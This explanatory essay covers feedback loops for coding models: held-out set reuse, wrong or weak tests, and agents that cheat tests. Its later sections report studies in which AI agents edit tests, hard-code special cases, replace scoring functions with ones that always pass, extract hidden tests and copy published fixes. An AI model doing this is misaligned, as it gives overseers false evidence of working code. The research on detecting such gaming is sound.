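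The guarantee covers up to *m* questions. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true value, as long as fewer than *B* questions have training results off by more than τ/2. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided *B* grows more slowly than the square of that size.

These proofs cover the worst case, and the sample sizes they require can be very large. The formula in the proof gives nearly 14 million held-out items for 100 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence. The algorithm may work well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will with a test suite of ordinary size.

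### Reuse did less damage than the theory allowed

Researchers had reused some well-known test sets for years, so these results raised the suspicion that much of the reported progress was overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled images. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new test sets.

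Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. But the models kept almost the same order, and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the top model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a weaker model's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each additional point on the old CIFAR-10 set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

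Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison because the organisers set aside data for the final ranking from the start. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs et al. (2019) compared the public rankings, which competitors could see as they worked, with the final rankings in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that a researcher who uses the held-out score only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder. Real competitors also rarely submit random answers and combine them by vote, so the worst case is a poor guide to their behavior.

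### Agents that reuse a held-out set

Two 2026 studies measured this kind of reuse by language-model agents. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed machine-learning models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents received a validation score after each attempt but couldn't see the validation examples. Over up to several hundred attempts, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on a separate set that the agents never used. When the researchers replaced the score with one bit, "improved" or "not improved", the agents did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks.

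Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents rarely overfit this way because good strategies can be described briefly. A short description has little room for facts about particular validation examples. They had one agent summarise each strategy in 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation set. At 38 of 41 points in the runs, the fresh agent's result was at most 5% worse in relative terms.

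The agents did overfit when they could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the separate result. The agents had often trained their models on the validation examples. The experiment changed the access, the instructions and, for several tasks, the data, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

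Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, found more false progress, although it did little damage. In each of 200 rounds, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a program that classified rows in a data table. Several rules for accepting changes used the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples throughout. With 2,000 examples, the worst rule accepted about 430 changes over 30 runs, and 89 of them (20.7%) brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Yet the final programs under this rule had a true gain of 6.7 percentage points, which the reused examples overstated by only about half a point.

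The researchers' own rule, REUSE, returns only an accept-or-reject decision and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It accepted no false improvements and ended with a gain of 7.0 points. But another strict rule also accepted none, so the study doesn't separate the effects of limited feedback and stronger evidence requirements. The other rule was far too strict for the smaller set, where its programs gained only 2.4 points.

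### From data sets to test suites

The basic reasoning also applies to an agent that revises code against a fixed test suite. More submissions and more detailed results give it more opportunity to fit the tests. Running several agents can make this worse if they share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when competitors use several accounts, the data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

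The statistical guarantees carry over poorly to test suites. They assume the held-out items are random draws from the cases that matter, whereas a developer chooses tests by hand and may leave out whole features. Test suites are also small. For the one-bit feedback, after 50 submissions and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues give a margin of 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 items. The same formula gives 33 points with 100 items.

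Competitions also have a different goal, which is to estimate the best score reliably, while a coding loop usually runs until every test passes. Under a Ladder with a 5-point step, a program that improved from passing 96 of 100 tests to passing all of them would get no new score, so the loop would have no signal to stop.

The reassuring results on reuse apply only partly here. An agent that sees only its total score on the hidden tests and makes ordinary repairs will probably gain little from that score, much like the agents that received only validation scores. But a program can contain a separate exception for every failed test, as the 2,900-line lookup table in SpecBench did, and a full failure log gives the agent the information it needs to write those exceptions. Providing that log is closer to letting the agent read the validation examples.

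No published study appears to have measured how quickly agents overfit to a hidden unit-test suite when they repeatedly see its results. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when models could submit repeatedly with feedback. It defined cheating as passing tests that contradict the specification, which is a different problem from overfitting to hidden tests. Measuring that overfitting would require giving the same agents different amounts of detail about one suite, then scoring their code on another suite not used in the loop.

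A benchmark can avoid the leak by withholding test results from the agent. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an agent works through 20 successive requests for changes to one program. A separate grader runs the hidden tests after every submission, but the agent never sees the results and must decide when each request is complete.

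## Wrong tests, and tests the model writes for itself

Most of the tests described so far were correct but checked too little. A test can also be wrong, either because its expected value is incorrect or because it requires something that isn't in the specification. Correct code then fails the test (a false rejection), and the loop prompts the model to revise it.

### A correct function and a wrong test

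One HumanEval problem asks for a function, `can_arrange`, that takes a list of numbers without duplicates and returns the largest index at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is no such index. Indices start at zero, so the answer for `[1, 2, 4, 3, 5]` is 3. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o solved this problem and checked its function against tests it had written. The code and inputs below are a simplified illustration of that case.

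The first function was correct:

```python
def can_arrange(arr):
    answer = -1
    for i in range(1, len(arr)):
        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            answer = i
    return answer
```

One of the tests was not. It expected 1 where the right answer was 4, as this test does:

```python
assert can_arrange([5, 4, 3, 2, 1]) == 1
```

Every number after the first is smaller than the one before it, so the largest such index is 4. The test gives the smallest. When the loop runs the test, the model learns that the function returned 4 and the test expected 1, but not which of the two is wrong. GPT-4o trusted the test and changed its reading of the problem. In the simplified version, the easiest revision is to return the first index found:

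```python
def can_arrange(arr):
    for i in range(1, len(arr)):
        if arr[i] < arr[i - 1]:
            return i
    return -1
```

The wrong test now passes. Correct tests such as `[1, 2, 4, 3, 5]` also pass, because the two functions agree on any list with at most one drop. The loop stops with a log that looks just like that of a successful repair, but the function now returns 1 for `[3, 1, 4, 2]`, where the specification requires 3.

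Whether a loop does more good than harm depends on what it sends back for revision. With *p*, *a* and *b* as before (the chances that an attempt is correct, that a wrong one passes and that a correct one fails), let *r* be the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program and *d* the chance that it spoils a correct one. One round then changes the share of correct programs by:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*r* − *pbd*

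Suppose the tests catch every wrong program but also reject 40% of correct ones. If the model gets 90 of 100 problems right at first, the loop sends back 10 wrong programs and 36 correct ones. Even if the model repairs all ten wrong programs, the round does net harm if it breaks more than ten of the 36 correct ones. If the model gets only 30 problems right at first, the loop sends back 70 wrong programs and 12 correct ones, so the round can fix many more programs than it can break. Wrong tests therefore do the most damage on tasks that the model already does well.

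### Wrong tests in trusted benchmarks

Wrong tests are common even in suites that experts have checked. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 issues from the original SWE-bench and kept 500 to create SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published an audit of the new benchmark, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, in February 2026.

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of about 82 of them (59.4%). Because problems with wrong tests are hard to pass, a sample of often-failed problems will contain many of them, so the 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. But those 82 are 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the audit didn't cover the other 362.

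In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the description didn't mention. One problem was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, use type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any check runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with a function at once. The problem description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

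The models are not shown these tests during the benchmark, so a wrong test only lowers their scores. In a correction loop, the effect would depend on the kind of fault. A model that is given the error "cannot import name get_annotation" can add a function with that name, which is easy and harmless. A wrong expected value like the one for `can_arrange` is worse, because no correct program can pass the test.

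A pass on a faulty test can be a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one Django issue, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. It had learned from its training data what the tests would require, so the pass is weak evidence that it can solve a new problem.

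OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time it started with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would raise the figure.

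This audit also counts a task as broken if its tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose that label more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review applied it to 4.1%. This helps explain why models can pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, so if 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

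OpenAI ran both audits and has an interest in the outcome, since its models look better if the benchmark is to blame for their remaining failures. But the audits also discredit one benchmark that OpenAI had created and another that it had recommended. The pyreverse and SymPy examples are easy to check, while the percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro differed by 49 tasks.

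### When code and tests share a misreading

Many tasks come without tests, so the model that writes the code often writes the tests too. If it believes that 1 is a prime number, it may write a function that returns True for 1 and a test that expects True for 1. The function passes, but that isn't evidence that the belief is right, because the test is based on the same belief.

Suppose a model reads a task correctly 80% of the time and always writes code that fits its reading. If the tests come from the same reading, the code always passes and is correct 80% of the time, the same as without tests. Now suppose the tests come from a separate reading that is also right 80% of the time, and two wrong readings match in one case out of four. Out of 100 tasks, code and tests are both right in 64 and share the same mistake in 1, so 98% of the passes are correct.

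Independence also causes false rejections. In the second case, the tests fail on 35 tasks, but the code is correct in 16 of them. A failure there is good evidence that the task was misread, but little evidence of whether the code or the test is wrong, so it makes sense to reread the specification before changing either.

An early method, CodeT, tried to get useful evidence from a model's own tests by generating a great many of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had one model write 100 programs and up to 500 tests for each HumanEval problem. They ran every program on every test, put programs that passed exactly the same tests into one group, and scored each group:

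score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

The method returns a program from the group with the highest score. It selects among finished programs and never revises them, so a wrong test can't damage correct code, though it can lead the method to choose an incorrect program. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single answer rose from 47.0% to 65.8%.

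Counting programs as well as tests helped on a problem that asks whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs that mishandled the boundary passed 226 tests, while the group of 61 correct programs passed 218. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests gave the correct group the higher score, 13,298 to 6,780.

The method assumes that the model draws programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs seldom agree with one another. The second assumption fails when the model repeatedly misreads a problem in the same way. In one problem, a list must be sorted in an order that depends on the "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the first value plus the last. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). The three correct programs passed 158 tests but scored only 474 (3 × 158),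 so the wrong group won. With the weaker model code-cushman-001, the winning group left out an available correct program on 53 of the 164 problems, and the researchers attributed 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the description.

Tests written by a much stronger model, code-davinci-002, raised InCoder's score on MBPP from 34.4% to 50.3%. The other OpenAI models gained only 1.8 to 4.3 points. These models are long obsolete, but researchers still build on the method. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), for example, uses the same agreement between programs and tests to discard tests that are probably invalid.

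### Loops driven by the model's own tests

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an early correction loop of this kind, had GPT-4 write up to six tests for each problem, run its program on them, and after a failure write a short note on what had gone wrong before trying again. This raised the share of correct solutions from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP.

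The researchers traced the difference to false passes. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Among programs that failed, 40% were correct on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues considered these false rejections the lesser problem, because a model may identify the test as wrong and keep its code, whereas a false pass ends the loop.

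Having tests at all did seem to help. On 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt, 68% with the full method and 52% when it had to reflect and revise without tests. Without tests, the model couldn't tell when its program was right and kept changing it. The last two results each differ from the first by only four problems.

Chen, Tao and colleagues object that Reflexion evaluated programs with the hidden tests before repairing them, so its gains don't show what a model can do with its own tests alone. If programs that passed the hidden tests were left unrevised, wrong tests were less likely to make the model break a correct program. Huang and colleagues had already found that early work on self-correction used the correct answers in a similar way.

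In their own study, the researchers removed this help. Four models each wrote ten tests per problem from the description, ran their programs on these tests and revised the programs after any failure, for up to two rounds. The feedback was either only the verdict or the full details of the failed test. For comparison, the researchers ran the same loop with the benchmark's tests. In another version, the model saw only a trace of how the variables changed as the program ran on the test inputs, without the expected values or the verdict. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved under the extended HumanEval+ tests. Results for versions with a loop are after two rounds.

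| Model | First attempt | Benchmark's tests, full details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, full details | Own test inputs, trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |

All four models did worse when they revised their code using tests they had written themselves than if they had stopped after the first attempt. More detailed feedback made the results even worse, because it included the tests' wrong expected values. The trace left those values out and had little effect either way. On `can_arrange`, GPT-4o kept its correct function when it was given only the trace. The results with the benchmark's tests are somewhat inflated, because tests that guided the revisions also count towards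 the score.

The models were better at writing valid test inputs than at working out the correct outputs. For HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct, but only 59% of its suites had no wrong outputs. If the errors had been spread evenly, only 34% of suites (0.898¹⁰) would have had none, so the errors must cluster on certain problems. With 20 tests per problem, the share of fully correct suites fell to 48%. A larger suite can catch more wrong code, but when the model writes the expected outputs, each added test may also have a wrong one and reject correct code.

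On HumanEval, 41% of the suites contained a wrong output and most first attempts were correct, so a failure was usually a false alarm. On LiveCodeBench, first attempts are wrong more often, so a failure was more likely to be justified. GPT-4o's score there rose from 46.0% to 49.1% with the bare verdict, mostly from problems of medium difficulty. The other three models gained nothing or got worse, and Claude fell from 55.8% to 49.3% with full details.

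These four models are much weaker than current ones, which presumably write better tests. Current models also write better code, so a smaller share of the programs that fail their tests is actually wrong. Whether such a loop now helps depends on whether the tests or the code have improved more, and the pass rate on the model's own tests can't show that.

### Test files that check very little

A test needs an assertion, the line that compares what the program did with what it should have done. Without one, the test fails only if the program crashes:

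```python
def test_is_prime():
    is_prime(9)
```

All four versions of `is_prime` from the first section pass this test. The test almost never rejects correct code, but it also accepts nearly all wrong code, so passing it barely changes the odds that the code is correct.

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) studied how often coding agents write such tests, using 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in 2,807 public projects. They grouped the added lines by pull request and test file, which gave 86,156 sets of changes, and searched each set for the assertion patterns of common testing tools. In 80.2% of these sets, they found no assertions or only kinds they class as weak.

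That figure overstates the problem for two reasons. First, the search covered only added lines, so a change to a file that already contained good assertions could count as having none. Among files the agents created from scratch, which are a better guide, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Second, the weak class includes assertions that something is true or false, even though `assert is_prime(7)` is a complete check for a function like `is_prime`.

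In another respect the figure overstates the quality of the tests, because the search could detect a strong assertion but not whether it compared the output with the right value. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex accounts for 65% of the pull requests, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of agents. Still, a reviewer who sees a new test file and a green check mark needs to open the file to learn what the tests check.

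Banik and colleagues found strong assertions in 25.6% of bug-fix changes and 18.2% of new-feature changes. They suggest asking for verification as a separate goal and automatically flagging new test files without assertions.

### Tests written from the specification

An obvious way to keep tests from inheriting the code's mistakes is to write the tests first. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this helps. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models then wrote tests either before any code or after the faulty program.

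Tests written first detected 25% of the faults, and tests written afterwards detected about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. For faults like these, passing the tests multiplies the odds that the code is correct by at most 1.33 (1/0.75) if the tests were written first and 1.16 (1/0.86) if they were written afterwards. The researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so tests would do better on a typical sample. Some faults may also have been missed because the model misunderstood the description in the same way while coding and while testing.

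Having a separate author write the tests doesn't solve the problem if that author reads the faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave 11 models 318 methods from real Java projects, each with a known bug and a later fix. They counted "misguided" tests, which pass on the buggy version and fail on the fixed one. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if Java stored them as different types. The buggy version returned false for "abc" stored as two different types, and a model wrote a test that expected false.

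Such a test wrongly passes the buggy code, and if someone later fixes the bug, it fails the corrected code. A loop that relies on the test would then push the model to put the bug back.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen reduced the number of misguided tests by having the model describe what a method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. Adding the description but leaving the code in the prompt did not help much. The tests written without the code also found substantially more bugs, and raised about as many false alarms on correct code as before. But the description came from the buggy code, so it recovered the intended behaviour for only some of the methods. A specification written by the user would avoid that weakness.

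Test coverage is a poor way to detect wrong tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that when models write tests from buggy code, the share of the code that the tests run is only weakly related to whether they find the bug. A wrong test runs the faulty line and passes because its expected value matches the faulty result. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) finds that taking expected values from a written specification improves fault detection but doesn't make it reliable, and recommends that people check those values.

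Some newer loops are designed to account for wrong tests. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model writes the tests before the code, and after a failure it may revise either. Such an agent could correct the expected value for `can_arrange` and keep its function. It could also change a correct test so that its wrong code passes.

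## Changing the tests or the scoring instead of the work

An agent sometimes needs to edit tests. Suppose the user decides that `is_prime` should return None, rather than False, for numbers below 1. An older test that expects False for -3 is now out of date, and the agent should update it. But if the agent changes the test for 4 to expect True so that a wrong function passes, it is tampering with the test. Both edits turn a failure into a pass by changing an expected value, so a reviewer can tell which one is legitimate only by checking the specification.

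### When a test should change

*Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a legitimate test repair as one in which the new test passes on the new version of the program and keeps the purpose of the old test. A computer can check whether the test passes, but a tampered test also passes, and it takes judgement to decide whether the test has kept its purpose.

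The researchers collected 500 cases from 15 open-source Java projects. In each case, a change to the program had broken a test, and the developers had updated it. Three models then tried to write these updates. GPT-5.4 produced a passing test in 31% of cases when it had only the failure log, and in 69% when it also had the changed files and related code. A failure message rarely shows what a test should now expect. In one case, the commit had changed 18 methods, and the test failed because of a class it used only indirectly.

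Across all conditions, the models wrote 92,054 repairs. A researcher checked a random sample of about 380 by hand for weakened tests, such as ones with assertions removed, and found seven (about 1.9%). The paper gives slightly different sizes for the sample. The sample seems to include repairs that didn't pass, so the rate among passing repairs may be higher. The setting also favoured honest work, because the program was right and the models had been asked to fix the test.

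Coding agents often change tests as part of ordinary work. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of commits by coding agents add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the task asked for new tests. A search for tampering found no case where an agent marked a test to be skipped, or where its version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. A check that flagged every changed test would therefore mostly flag legitimate work.

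### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench*, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in October 2025, avoids having to judge each edit by altering the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program can pass them. A one-off change gives a single test the wrong expected value. In the prime-number example, a correct function would fail because the expected value for 7 would be False. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected value, so passing would require both True and False for 7. A function that always gives the same answer for the same input can't do that.

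The researchers told the agents to implement the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flawed test. An agent that follows these instructions fails the task, so any pass means it violated the specification or changed the tests. The researchers call the pass rate on these tasks the cheating rate. It counts programs written to fit the wrong test as well as test tampering.

The researchers built 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the unchanged code and the developers' own fix failed the altered tests. They couldn't run this check on the LiveCodeBench tasks because they had no standard solutions for them.

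GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The LiveCodeBench figure may be low partly because models had no tools in the main runs. They saw the tests in the prompt and submitted code, while in the SWE-bench runs they could edit files and run commands. Giving models tools on LiveCodeBench raised the cheating rate for most of them.

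The models used four kinds of shortcut:

- They changed the tests, despite the instruction not to.
- They returned an object that reports itself equal to whatever the test compares it with.
- They kept a record of earlier calls, so that the same input could produce a different answer the second time.
- They wrote a special case for the input in the test.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their passing attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. Making the test files read-only would therefore stop most of the Claude models' shortcuts but a smaller share of GPT-5's.

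Passing an impossible task doesn't prove that the model knew it was breaking the specification. In one task, Django's code for connecting to MySQL had to replace an outdated setting, `db`, with `database`. The altered test expected the value of `db` when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred `db` and explained that this kept the program compatible with older settings. The explanation is plausible, and Zhong and his co-authors could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

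The models cheated most on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

### What raises and lowers the rate

The researchers varied the conditions one at a time and measured the effect on both the impossible tasks and the original ones.

| Change to the set-up | Cheating on impossible tasks | Results on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
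| Repeated submissions with feedback | Rose from 33% to 38% on conflicting SWE-bench, averaged over the models | Pass rate rose from 80% to 83% |
| Strictest wording instead of a looser one | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench | No significant difference |
| Tests hidden from the agent | Fell to near zero | Pass rate fell |
| Tests readable but not editable | Fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Better than with hidden tests |
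| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12% on conflicting SWE-bench, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Pass rate fell slightly |

Repeated submissions added 3 passes per 100 ordinary tasks and 5 cheats per 100 impossible ones. If these averages held, the extra passes would outnumber the extra cheats as long as impossible tasks were less than three eighths of the total. Few projects are likely to have that many impossible tasks, but a user who considers a false pass more harmful than a missed solution would set a lower limit on submissions.

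The loosest prompt told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. That may explain part of the 92%. However, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers dropped the request to pass the tests. The strictest prompt told the model to stop if a test contradicted the specification and not to shape the code to pass. It lowered o3's rate only to 33%. Wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

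Hiding the tests also removes information that the agent needs to do the work honestly, as in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. Making the tests read-only keeps that information available, but the agent can still write special cases and can no longer make the legitimate repairs described above. An agent that has the option to stop no longer has to choose between cheating and failing, but it may give up on a task it could have solved.

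In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer models on the LiveCodeBench part of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. No model passed a conflicting task. Every pass came from a special case in the code or a rule changed to fit the wrong test.

Ghosh then repeated 60 of the one-off tasks with different sentences added to Sonnet's instructions. Sonnet cheated on 22 tasks with no added sentence, 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and 6 when told either that a person would review the work or that the session was recorded. A plain instruction not to special-case the tests reduced the number to 1. Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks in each condition. The plain instruction worked best without mentioning an observer, so the prospect of being caught can't be the whole explanation.

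Instructions don't always work this well. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR added four different instructions to a task in which o3 had to speed up a program. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 planned a shortcut in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with real research. These results come from different models and tasks, so a developer would have to test an instruction on the agent that will receive it.

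Repeated failure seems to be only part of the reason for cheating. In Ghosh's runs, 16 of the 55 cheating programs had the special case in their first version, written before the model had run any test. Cheats and honest runs were about equally likely to follow a series of failures. The models often read the test file, saw the value that contradicted the specification, and immediately wrote code for it. These results fit the modest effect of repeated submissions in *ImpossibleBench*. Limiting the number of attempts would prevent only some of the cheating.

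### A rule learned from legitimate repairs

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent that has repaired outdated tests carries its notes into a different kind of task.

In ten sessions, each agent worked on a small, correct function that it had no permission to edit. The project's history showed that the developers had changed the function on purpose. The test was out of date, so updating it was the right repair. The agents often recorded a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test".

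With these notes, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed. The most common method of cheating was changing the tests.

The researchers also wrote 50 tasks in which a correct test failed because the function was broken. In one, a program has to keep certain records for 3,650 days, but the function returns 0 days for a type of record missing from its list. The agent could not edit the function, so the correct response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Agents with notes from the earlier repairs rewrote correct tests so that they no longer detected such faults. One agent rewrote a test to accept a function that gave administrator rights to an unknown role.

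The agents' notes were accurate for the original tasks, but they left out the reason for the repair, which was that the developers had deliberately changed what the function should do. Including this reason would make a note safer, although Liang and colleagues found in other experiments that agents sometimes also apply full transcripts too broadly.

### Shortcuts on tasks that can be solved

The tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so it can't show how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work. METR's 2025 report covers tasks that had honest solutions. It uses "reward hacking" for any way of cheating on a task, including changing the tests or scoring code, or finding the stored answer.

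In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the already calculated answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing. In another task, o3 wrote solutions that did almost nothing and replaced the function that evaluated them with one that always reported success.

METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the attempts. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

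An agent that controls the scoring environment can get a high score without solving the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an agent that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built to demonstrate this. The agent scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making the test software report every test as passed.

A year later, cheating had become common enough to make one of METR's main measurements unusable. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected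 answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

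The newest models don't all behave this way. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for passes that broke the rules on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. It found them in 10 of 78 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol (12.8%), 3 of 67 for Claude Opus 5 and none of 68 for GPT-6 Astra. With so few tasks, Astra's true rate could be as high as 5%.

Retrieving a known solution is a different problem. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports measurements published in July 2026 by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. A model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Opus found the developers' fix on the web in 57% of all runs, and in the copy of the project's history that came with the task in 9%.

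Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again.

| Model | Standard set-up | Strict set-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, while Opus 4.8 lost 14. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes had used a retrieved fix, those passes made up about 55 points of its score, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those issues without the fix.

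The tests in these runs were unchanged, and a patch copied from the developers probably works. Passing is therefore good evidence that the issue is resolved, but not that the model could resolve a new issue with no published fix. In one run, the agent came closer to gaming the tests by obtaining the hidden test files and hard-coding the error text they checked for.

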